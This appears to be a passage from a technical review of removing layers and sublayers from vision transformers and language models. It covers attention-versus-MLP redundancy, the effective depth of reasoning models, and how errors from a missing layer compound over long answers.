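Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed sublayers from ViTs at random, but always kept the first layer. Removing attention sublayers lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of MLPs. They recognized that this was unusual, because earlier work on language models had suggested that removing MLPs does more harm, and their own language experiments had shown the same.

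They also restricted attention without removing it, using a mask that let each patch attend only to patches within a set horizontal or vertical distance. The CLS token could still exchange information with every patch. Although the models had trained without this limit, accuracy fell only gradually as the distance shrank. Blocking the same number of patch pairs at random usually reduced accuracy more, so ViTs seem to rely more on nearby patches than on distant ones. The main exception was a large ViT trained on only 1.3 million images.

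As described earlier, ViTs can work without patches exchanging information in the last layers, so the last attention sublayers seem to matter mainly for gathering information into the CLS token.

In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) applied He and colleagues' method to five image models. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base share the same 12-layer architecture. DINOv2 has 40 layers, while DINOv3 and SwinV2 have 24 each. SwinV2 restricts attention to small windows and progressively merges neighbouring patches.

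Viespoli and Nanni conclude that the more redundant sublayer type varies between image models. Attention sublayers were the first candidates for removal by cosine score in DINOv2 and SwinV2, while MLP sublayers were the first in ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. In DeiT-Base, 11 of the 12 MLP sublayers scored lower than any attention sublayer.

Their accuracy results are more uniform than this ranking. For four of the models, they trained a new linear classifier on top of each damaged network, with the rest frozen, and tested it on 12 image datasets ranging from plankton to tree bark. The table shows the typical change in accuracy, in percentage points, using an estimate of the median that a single extreme dataset can't dominate.

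| Model | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLP sublayers | Without 8 whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| SwinV2 | +0.4 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| ViT-Base | −17.9 | −2.0 | −13.1 |
| DINOv3 | −46.5 | −27.5 | −26.4 |

In all four models, removing MLP sublayers gave better results than removing attention sublayers. The unweighted averages over the 12 collections show the same order at every number of removals that Viespoli and Nanni list for both types. So although the type with the lower cosine score varies between image models, removing attention is consistently worse, at least when the classifier can adapt.

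The gains from removing sublayers may not mean that the model got better. Each classifier trained for only five passes through the data, and a few had barely begun to learn. On a collection of tumour images with only 192 for training, the classifier for intact DINOv2 put every test image in one class and scored 41.7%, while the classifier for DINOv2 with eight MLP sublayers removed scored 85.0%. Removing sublayers may have made the features easier to learn from quickly.

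DINOv3 did significantly worse than its intact version in every configuration tested. Viespoli and Nanni suspect this is because it is a small model distilled from one with about 7 billion parameters, which may leave it little spare capacity. They tested no other distilled model, so this explanation is still a guess.

### The same architecture with two training histories

Comparing ViT-Base with DeiT-Base shows how much of this depends on training. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy after Viespoli and Nanni removed the lowest-scoring whole layers, keeping the original classifiers and doing no retraining.

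| Layers removed | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| 1 | 73.2 | 81.4 |
| 2 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 72.2 |

The architecture can't explain a gap of 69 points. ViT-Base was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection before fine-tuning, whereas DeiT-Base was trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. This fits the 2021 finding that more pretraining data makes ViTs less tolerant of missing layers. But DeiT's training also uses strong augmentation and regularization, including stochastic depth, which randomly skips parts of the network during training and so exposes the model to this kind of damage.

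Some of ViT-Base's fragility also comes from which layers were removed. Viespoli and Nanni chose them using scores computed on enlarged 64-pixel images. When they computed the scores on 500 ordinary ImageNet photographs instead, removing one layer lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by 4.3 points rather than 7.1, and removing four left it at 9.7% rather than 3.3%. The new scores did not improve DeiT-Base's results, and with five layers removed, its accuracy was 13 points lower than with the original scores.

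### Ten layers or twenty halves in DINOv2

DINOv2 kept 98.4% of its ImageNet accuracy after losing ten whole layers, without retraining. It kept only 83.7% after losing ten attention sublayers and 89.5% after losing ten MLP sublayers. Taken at face value, these results mean that removing both sublayers of a layer does less harm than removing either one alone.

However, the comparison is between layers at different depths. Counting from 0, the ten lowest-scoring whole layers are layers 2 to 10 and layer 38, while the ten lowest-scoring attention sublayers and the ten lowest-scoring MLP sublayers are all in the last ten layers, 30 to 39. The result may mean only that DINOv2 depends more on its last ten layers than on its early ones.

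The two sublayer results can be compared because they cover the same ten layers. Removing attention from those layers did more harm than removing the MLPs. The cosine score gives the opposite ranking, with similarities of 0.974 to 0.998 for the attention sublayers and 0.918 to 0.972 for the MLP sublayers.

There is a further problem with the scores for DINOv2. Let $X$ be the stream before a layer, $Y$ the stream after its attention sublayer, and $Z$ the stream after its MLP sublayer. For any three vectors,

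$$|\cos(X,Y) - \cos(Y,Z)| \le \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(X,Z)},$$

and the same inequality holds for averages over many tokens. For layer 1 of DINOv2, Viespoli and Nanni list average similarities of 0.593 across attention, 0.231 across the MLP and 0.977 across the whole layer. The left side is then 0.36 and the right side only 0.21, which is impossible. Several other layers of DINOv2 break the inequality too.

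At least some of these published values therefore can't be the similarities that the method defines. One possible cause is that DINOv2 multiplies each sublayer's output by learned factors before adding it to the residual stream, and a similarity calculation could easily omit this step. The error would affect which sublayers Viespoli and Nanni removed but not the accuracy they measured afterwards, which is another reason to trust the accuracies more than the scores.

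### The order reverses when a language model becomes a search model

A dense retriever turns the query and each document into a vector, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. E5-Mistral is a dense retriever made by further training Mistral 7B, so it has the same architecture as the model in He and colleagues' experiment. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, used the same cosine score to choose which parts of E5-Mistral to remove, again without retraining. They measured how well it ranked documents on 13 search datasets, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

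| Removed | Mistral 7B, eight benchmarks | E5-Mistral, document search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 | 59.1 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 69.8 | 54.3 |
| 8 MLP sublayers | 53.4 | 57.2 |
| 8 whole layers | 58.6 | 23.8 |
| 16 attention sublayers | – | 2.7 |
| 16 MLP sublayers | – | 24.7 |
| 16 whole layers | – | 12.9 |

Removing attention sublayers hurt Mistral 7B less than removing MLP sublayers, but the reverse was true for the retriever E5-Mistral. Lei and colleagues point out that a language model can often predict the next token from nearby text, whereas a retriever has to represent the meaning of a whole passage in a single vector.

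Lei and colleagues also removed sublayers from ordinary Mistral 7B before training it as a retriever. This greatly narrowed the gap. The full model scored 56.1, the one without 16 attention sublayers 53.7, and the one without 16 MLP sublayers 55.3. Even with 24 of its 32 MLP sublayers missing, the model scored 53.2. They report the same trends in Llama 3 8B, three Qwen 2.5 models and ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT.

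### When losing half a layer is worse than losing all of it

Like DINOv2, several other models seem to do better without whole layers than without the same number of attention or MLP sublayers. Mistral 7B scored 58.6 without eight whole layers but 53.4 without eight MLP sublayers, largely because removing the MLP sublayers lowered its HellaSwag score to 33.6. E5-Mistral did better without 16 whole layers than without 16 attention sublayers. ViT-Base and DINOv3, with retrained classifiers, also did better without eight whole layers than without eight attention sublayers.

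This can happen if a layer's attention and MLP outputs partly cancel. Suppose attention moves the stream by +3 in some direction and the MLP then moves it by −2. Removing the whole layer leaves the stream off by 1. Removing only the MLP leaves it off by 2, and removing only attention leaves it off by 3 if the MLP still subtracts 2.

Some evidence suggests that attention and MLP sublayers have opposite effects. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which the token vectors spread, before and after each sublayer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the network's bottleneck, attention raised effective rank by about 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The signs were opposite in all six combinations of model and dataset. However, two updates can have opposite effects on effective rank without cancelling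 as vectors.

Differences in depth explain the result equally well, because the score picks different layers for each kind of removal. Bhojanapalli and colleagues chose layers at random, which favours neither kind, and found that removing only attention or only MLPs hurt ViTs less than removing the same number of whole layers. They took this as a sign that the two halves of a layer do not depend strongly on each other. Testing whether the halves cancel in Mistral or DINOv2 would require removing attention alone, MLPs alone, and both from the same set of layers.

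### Attention as the only route between tokens

Attention is the only part of a standard Transformer that moves information from one token to another. This is true of both image and language models, so it can't by itself explain why they differ. It does explain why accuracy falls so far when all attention is removed from ViT-Base, because the CLS token is then identical for every image. After Viespoli and Nanni removed all 12 attention sublayers and trained new classifiers, average accuracy was 15.1%, almost the same as after removing all 12 layers (14.3%). Removing all 12 MLP sublayers instead left average accuracy at 57.3%.

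DINOv2 still reached 55.0% without any attention because its standard classifier uses the average of the patch vectors as well as the CLS token, so some information about the image reaches the classifier directly. This score would be impossible if the classifier used only the CLS token.

The difference between image and language models may come from how much information has to move between tokens, and how late in the network it has to move. A ViT has to collect an answer in its CLS token by the last layer, and E5-Mistral has to do much the same in the last token of a passage. An ordinary language model makes a prediction at every position, and the token at that position already carries much of the information needed for the prediction.

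The reversal between Mistral and E5-Mistral is the best support for this account, because the two models have the same architecture. The results for ViTs and for the last ten layers of DINOv2 also fit. SwinV2 fits less well, because it averages its final patch vectors instead of using a CLS token, yet with new classifiers it also did better without MLPs than without attention. It averaged 76.4% with 16 of its 24 attention sublayers removed and 83.1% with 16 MLP sublayers removed, so filling a CLS token can't be the only reason that image models need attention.

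### Small attention outputs

In the journal version of their study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), He and colleagues propose another cause. They argue that attention changes the residual stream little in language models because attention patterns are sparse, token vectors have become too alike, and attention outputs are small.

Simple arithmetic shows how averaging can make outputs small. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. If it weights $n$ independent vectors of length $v$ equally, the average has length $v/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging over 100 tokens shrinks the output to a tenth. The cosine score then shrinks even more. For an update at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long,

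$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2},$$

so an output one third as long gets about one ninth of the score.

Attention can also do very little when its pattern is sparse. *ShishuLM* (2025) notes that earlier studies found many heads that attend almost exclusively to a single token, often the first in the text. Such a head moves hardly any information, whatever the input.

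The low scores for attention seem to have little to do with what a model learns. He and colleagues tracked the scores in MAP-Neo-7B, an open language model, every 500 billion training tokens. Attention scored lower than the MLPs at every stage. The MLP scores rose gradually, while the attention scores changed much more slowly. In the 2026 version of their paper, they found that attention also looks redundant in models with random weights, which they see as evidence that the redundancy is built into the architecture. A low score therefore can't show that a trained attention sublayer is useless, since the score was already low before training.

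*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) examines redundancy more directly, by testing whether attention adds information that a token's vector lacked. It trained linear probes to predict attention outputs in two GPT-2 models from the residual stream just before attention. The probe's error was less than a fifth of the output's length for 34% of heads, and more than half for another 25%. This suggests that a linear map could replace many heads, but the model may still need their outputs.

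Small outputs therefore explain attention's low scores well, but they are a weaker explanation of why language models still work when attention sublayers are removed. Lei and colleagues used the score to find E5-Mistral's 16 least important attention sublayers, but removing them almost destroyed the model's ability to search.

### Late MLPs as part of the output step

Language models may need their late MLP sublayers because these help turn the residual stream into a next-token prediction. Men and colleagues tested this idea in the last layer of Llama 2 7B, measuring perplexity on 100 samples from books.

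| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 | – |
| Attention | 7.65 | 0.01 |
| MLP | 12.35 | 0.49 |
| Both | 13.37 | 0.56 |

Nearly all the damage from removing the last layer comes from removing its MLP. This supports the view that the last MLP works together with the output matrix, but only for one layer of one model. It also fits the results for E5-Mistral, which does not choose tokens from a vocabulary and tolerates losing more of its MLPs.

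Tyukin and colleagues, however, found that removing the MLPs from the last tenth of Llama 2 13B's layers left its MMLU score at 54.7. When they kept the last layer intact and removed MLPs from the layers just before it, the score fell to 34.4. They suggest that the last MLP works poorly when its input has been altered. If so, keeping it after removing the MLPs before it would hurt performance, at least on this test.

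The evidence for this is shaky. In the experiment that spared the last layer, Tyukin et al. report identical scores for removing MLPs and removing whole layers on the other three benchmarks, for both models and at every number of removals. This is probably a copying error, and it casts some doubt on the MMLU figures as well. When He et al. removed the four lowest-scoring MLP sublayers from the same model, its MMLU score stayed at 54.8.

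### Random choice or choice by score

Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed sublayers at random, while most later researchers chose them by cosine score. This probably doesn't explain why results for image and language models conflict. Removing attention hurt image models more than removing MLPs did under both rules. In Llama 2 models, removing MLPs did more harm on average, whether He and colleagues chose sublayers by score or Tyukin and colleagues chose them by position.

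The rule for choosing sublayers affects how much harm their removal does. With retrained classifiers, ViT-Base lost 0.1 points without its four lowest-scoring MLP sublayers and 9.2 points without four random ones. SwinV2 gained 1.3 points without eight MLP sublayers chosen by score and lost 6.9 without eight random ones. In DINOv2, random choice was not significantly worse overall. Viespoli and Nanni did not run random removals of attention alone, so their experiment can't show whether random choice changes which type is more harmful to remove. The same test is missing for large language models. Random choice would remove early attention sublayers more often than the score does, which might make attention look less dispensable.

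### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One could test the role of the CLS token by training two ViTs that differ only in whether the classifier uses the CLS token or the average of the patch tokens. If late attention matters mainly because it moves information into the CLS token, the model that averages patch tokens should tolerate losing late attention much better.

An experimenter could also test the idea that late MLPs belong to the output step by removing them from a language model and retraining only its output matrix. This should recover much of the lost accuracy if those MLPs mainly translate the residual stream into token probabilities, but much less if they supply knowledge or carry out further steps of computation.

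An experimenter could test whether it matters how much information has to travel by removing the same late attention sublayers from one language model and comparing its performance on two sets of questions. The answers in one set would depend on the last few words, and the answers in the other on a detail many pages earlier. The eight benchmarks that He and colleagues used contain mostly short texts, on which removing late attention may do the least harm.

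## Hard reasoning tasks and the use of depth

Measurements inside intact language models give little sign that they use more layers on harder problems. Yet long mathematical reasoning is among the first abilities to fail when layers are removed, as we would expect if harder problems did use more layers. Both findings can be true because a model works on a hard problem over thousands of tokens, and a missing layer affects every one of them.

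### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues studied the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, using just 10 random GSM8K problems in most tests. They compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The updates also changed direction where the ratio dropped. They pointed against the stream for much of the first half, as if erasing earlier features, and along it in the second half.

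To see which layers build on one another, they skipped one layer and measured how much the update $g_l = a_l + m_l$ of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\|g_l - \bar g_l\|}{\|g_l\|}.$$

They recorded the largest change in later layers' updates across all tokens and problems, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the second half changed these updates much less than skipping one in the first half. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output, so they evidently contribute to it mostly without relying on each other.

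In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. They conclude that late layers refine the prediction of the current token and don't compute results that later tokens reuse.

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a layer can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and a late layer has few above it. The test also used the same text in both runs, so it leaves out any influence through the tokens a model writes. When a model writes its own answer, a late layer can change which token the model picks, and that token becomes input for everything that follows.

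### Little sign of extra depth for harder problems

Csordás and colleagues summarized depth use in a single number, the depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later positions. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0, and if all four effects are equal it is 2.5. A model that relied more on late layers for hard problems should have a higher score on them.

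The score was flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across the number of facts the model must combine to answer a question in the MQuAKE dataset. With 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small trend. It could also have missed extra computation on the current token in the later layers, since it measures only effects on later positions.

Csordás and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on individual problems, and the results supported the same conclusion. They replaced one token's stream at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, the tokens for later steps stopped mattering at about the same depth as those for earlier steps. If the model worked through the steps one after another in successive layers, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until deeper layers.

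Transformers can, however, learn to use more depth for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics and found this pattern, most strongly in a design that reuses the same weights in different layers. This evidence comes from only four examples.

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deep models compute things that shallow ones don't. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) from that at each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers). Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. They take this as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

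*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes the same stretching in Transformers of different depths trained on identical synthetic data, provided they had enough layers to do the task. But the best-matching layers may not match closely. If the larger Qwen model also computed something new, its layers could still match in the same order, and the new part would show up as prediction error.

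### Larger models and models trained to reason

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and to versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. One of its measures of effective depth is the layer at which updates switch from pointing against the stream to pointing along it. The table gives that layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth.

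| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B instruct (28 layers) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5B long reasoning | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 7B instruct (28 layers) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7B long reasoning | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 14B instruct (48 layers) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 14B long reasoning | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 32B instruct (64 layers) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 32B long reasoning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

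The fraction changes little with size, so the number of layers past the turning point grows as models get deeper. Training for long reasoning doesn't raise the fraction either. On GSM8K, it is lower for the reasoning version than for the instruct version at every size. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they use longer text, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

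They also conclude that difficulty makes no real difference. In the instruct models, though, the turning point comes later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag at all four sizes. It comes earlier on the much harder AIME24 than on GSM8K, so the gap between GSM8K and HellaSwag looks more like a difference between mathematics and ordinary prose than an effect of difficulty.

The measurements are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their second measure finds the layer where the provisional prediction comes close to the final one in KL divergence. By that measure, the 1.5B reasoning model has an effective depth of 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME24. A third measure, based on how many of the top five tokens the two predictions share, gives 0.86 to 0.97 for all the models. Depending on the measure, either a third of the layers or almost none come after the effective depth. None of the three measures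 shows that a model can work without those layers.

### Some tokens need more depth than others

Averages over many tokens can hide differences between individual tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the intermediate predictions of four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, and later layers replaced about 80% of these predictions.

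Predictions of function words and punctuation settled in early layers, and those of nouns and verbs in later ones. In factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most depth, since the rest is easier to predict once the model has "New". The depth a model uses therefore does vary with difficulty, at least from one token to the next.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, where they controlled difficulty more tightly. They gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related, which required combining 2 to 10 stated relationships. Every answer was a single token, so no averaging was needed. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long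 ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed such effects because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over whole answers. They acknowledge that their own evidence for pretrained models is limited. The evidence was clearer when they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Those models solved longer chains at later layers, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in training. Models fine-tuned only through small additions to the attention weights avoided both problems, but solved short and long chains at similar depths.

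### Removing one or two layers from a reasoning model

Experiments that remove layers give a very different impression of how much spare depth models have. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and ran similar tests on s1.1-7B, a 28-layer model fine-tuned for long reasoning. They reduced the number of layers in three ways: deleting the layers with the lowest Block Influence, deleting layers from the end while keeping the last one, and merging similar layers.

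As Wang and colleagues deleted layers from Qwen3-8B by Block Influence, its MMLU score declined only gradually, but its score on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The next table gives the percentage of AIME24 problems that Qwen3-8B solved, averaged over the three methods, as they raised the limit on thinking tokens.

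| Layers removed | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 14.8 |

Qwen3-8B still gained from thinking longer with one layer missing, but with two missing it solved few problems at any length. The paper's introduction describes a collapse after one layer is removed, which is too strong for Qwen3-8B on average. The description fits s1.1-7B better, since that model lost much of its ability to benefit from longer thinking with one layer missing and scored close to zero on AIME24 with two missing.

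### Loops are a symptom

Many of the damaged models repeated the same text over and over. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 10 times. The intact s1.1-7B looped in 30% of its answers, and removing one layer raised this to between 77% and 97%, depending on the method.

Intact Qwen3-8B looped in 10% of answers. Deleting the two layers with the lowest Block Influence made it loop in every answer. One of those layers was layer 17, whose removal alone had raised perplexity by only 2.5% in Garcia's test. Removing two layers by merging instead left the looping rate at 10%.

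Fine-tuning the damaged models on 1,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the loops but didn't restore their ability to reason. In one example, s1.1-7B without one layer repeated a single sentence about the number 17. After fine-tuning, it wrote a tidy solution but chose the wrong prime and answered 5 instead of 110. It also resumed checking its work about as often as the intact model did. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples helped considerably more, but still restored only part of what s1.1-7B had lost when two layers were removed.

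Recovery was better for Qwen3-8B, which reached 57% on AIME24 with two late layers deleted and small added matrices trained in their place. Wang and colleagues inflated this figure by using the test problems themselves to pick the best of five learning rates, and a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. Under the same treatment, also with two layers deleted, s1.1-7B reached 7% at best.

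Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that repetition isn't the underlying problem in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen and Llama, removing some layers sharply lowered mathematics and coding scores but left the text fluent. In Mistral, removing layer 24 caused heavy repetition but didn't lower scores, because the model gave a valid answer before the repetition began.

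### Arithmetic fails at the first token

Some of the damage from removing layers appears before the model has written much text. Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered its accuracy on 200 such sums. The model wrote no reasoning, so errors could not build up. In a word problem, one damaged model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192, then used the wrong number in the next step.

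Removing a quarter of the layers nearly destroyed performance on GSM8K, and training restored only part of it. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the remaining weights on solutions the intact model had written for GSM8K's training problems. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after the layers were removed and recovered to 51.5% at best. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral 7B recovered to only 11.3%, down from 46.1% when intact.

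Much longer training may not be enough either. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, was trained on about 94 billion tokens after the removal. Shrestha and colleagues found that it still did badly on simple sums, even after further fine-tuning. They treat this as only suggestive, since Minitron lost twice the share of layers and was trained differently. The company behind Minitron reported better results after further training on mathematics and code.

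### How small errors add up

Long answers make any such weakness worse. Suppose that each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of containing a fatal error, one that makes the final answer wrong. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens survives is

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

| Fatal errors per token | 1 token | 300 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
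|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 99.7% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 97% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 74% | 0.03% |

A tenfold rise in the error rate, from the second row to the third, lowers accuracy on a one-token answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On an 8,000-token answer, the same rise reduces the chance of a correct answer from nearly even to almost zero.

The agreement figures from Lad and colleagues' layer removals show how such rates could arise. At 95% agreement, an 8,000-token answer contains about 400 differences. Most will be harmless changes of wording. If one difference in 1,000 makes the answer wrong, the model succeeds 67% of the time. Under the same assumption, it succeeds 11% of the time at 72% agreement.

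The independence assumption is clearly false, because a model that has started to loop is likely to stay in the loop, so errors cluster. Reasoning models also catch some of their mistakes. If a model repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the effective error rate falls to $\varepsilon(1-c)$. An intact model that makes one error per 1,000 tokens and repairs 90% of its errors would succeed on 45% of its 8,000-token answers. If removing a layer doubled the errors and lowered the share repaired to 80%, success would fall to 4%. Losing the ability to check could therefore matter as much as making more mistakes. Before fine-tuning, s1.1-7B checked its work less than half as often after losing one layer.

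### Checking the calculation against longer answers

The formula predicts that damage should hurt performance more on problems with longer answers, even if the intact model always solves them. Song and Zheng (2026) provide data that can test this in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, though for narrower MLP sublayers rather than missing layers. They took problems that a model had solved in all of at least 512 attempts, split them in half by the length of the original answers, and then removed 30% of the width of the model's MLP sublayers.

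The prediction in the next table comes from the formula, with the error rate set to match the shorter half. HumanEval+ contains programming problems, and Minerva contains mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Tokens, shorter and longer half | Accuracy, shorter half | Predicted, longer half | Actual, longer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, HumanEval+ | 137 and 286 | 66% | 42% | 48% |
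| GLM-4.7-Flash, HumanEval+ | 105 and 217 | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Minerva | 464 and 898 | 96% | 92% | 83% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Minerva | 283 and 496 | 82% | 71% | 59% |

Results were always worse on the half with longer solutions, as the formula predicts, but in three of the four cases they were worse than length alone would explain. Problems with longer solutions probably also have harder steps. The comparison is rough because problems differ within each half and the damaged models wrote answers of a different length.

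In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, removing any one of most layers barely affected the models' summaries of news articles, so having to generate a longer text isn't enough to cause failure either. A summary can still be adequate with an odd word in it, but a single wrong digit or missing bracket may ruin a proof or a program.

### One attempt or two thousand

A model that usually fails may still succeed occasionally. Song and Zheng therefore measured both single-attempt accuracy and coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. They allowed 2,048 attempts per mathematics problem and 512 per programming problem, and did not retrain the models after damaging them.

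With half of the experts removed from their MLP sublayers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash kept all of their original coverage on average, but only 93% and 76% of their single-attempt accuracy, respectively. Correct answers became rarer, but the models could still solve as many problems over repeated attempts.

Removing half of the layers left only 9.4% and 5.4% of the original coverage. This largely confirms that reasoning depends on depth, but the comparison with removing unused experts is uneven. Removing unused experts doesn't change how many experts each token passes through, whereas removing half of the layers cuts the active parameters nearly in half.

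Results from lighter layer removal are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues. Song and Zheng removed two of GLM-4.7-Flash's 47 layers, or about 4%. When they chose the layers by their effect on perplexity, the model still solved 27 of 30 problems from the 2026 AIME at least once. When they removed layers near the end instead, it solved only three. Some of the collapse after light removal may therefore come from a poor choice of layers. Solving a problem at least once shows that the model can still reach the answer, but single attempts may succeed far less often.

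Letting a model write more doesn't make up for a large share of missing layers. With 30% of its layers missing, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved about 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, whether its limit was 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. With 60% missing, it solved none of the problems in 512 attempts each. Its answers were also much shorter, because it was finishing with wrong answers instead of running out of tokens.

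### Why both findings can be true

If a model uses the same layers for every token, on easy and hard problems alike, it has no layers that only hard problems use and none that hard reasoning can do without. As problems get harder, the model mainly uses more tokens. Csordás and colleagues describe written reasoning as a way around fixed depth, in which the model writes an intermediate result into the text, reads it back, and passes it through all the layers again. If a layer is removed, all 8,000 passes needed to write an 8,000-token answer run without it.

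Late layers can matter in this process even if they only refine the current prediction. When two digits are nearly tied, a small shift in probability can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the solution builds on that digit. Csordás and colleagues' test on future tokens can't detect this effect because it keeps the text fixed.

Csordás and colleagues found that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on one another but a substantial effect on the output. This suggests that a low effective depth does not make the remaining layers unnecessary, and the findings would conflict only if it did. An experiment could directly test the explanation that most of the harm comes from mistakes that feed back into the text. It would skip the same late layer while the model reads a correct solution and predicts each next token, and again while the model writes the solution itself. If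 the explanation is right, the damage should be much smaller when the model reads the correct solution.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of ready-made answers, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, sustain a calculation or end its answer at the right point. The score also doesn't change unless a wrong option becomes more probable than the right one.

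Multiple-choice tests can greatly understate the damage from removing layers. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and fine-tuned it on the intact model's answers, it kept nearly 90% of its score on multiple-choice and similar tests but only 63% on tests that required it to write an answer. Gromov and colleagues' finding that a model can lose many deep layers with little effect on MMLU therefore can't be extended to mathematics.

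The same caution applies to the evidence that language models can lose attention with less harm than MLPs, which comes mostly from multiple-choice tests. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) cut MLPs and kept attention. At a pruning ratio of 22.5%, Qwen3-14B solved 88% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 62% under another pruning method. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, but it suggests that writing a working program may require more of a model's attention sublayers than picking an answer from a list.

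## Theory and small models of why a layer can be lost

For small disturbances, the same formula describes how errors from a missing layer or a noisy input travel through a Transformer. The formula shows which quantities determine the damage, but only measurements on trained models can give their values.

### How an error travels

Let $f_l$ be everything layer $l$ adds to the residual stream, from its attention and MLP sublayers together, so that

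$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

Skipping layer $s$ leaves the stream short by exactly that layer's update. The error that reaches the next layer is therefore

$$e_{s+1} = -f_s(h_s).$$

The next layer now receives $h + e$ instead of $h$. If $e$ is small, the layer's update changes by about $Je$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its update with respect to its input. The old error also stays in the stream, so each later layer multiplies the error by $I + J$:

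$$e_L \approx -(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{s+1})\,f_s(h_s).$$

Input noise $\delta$ passes through the same kind of product, starting from the first layer:

$$e_L \approx (I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_0)\,\delta.$$

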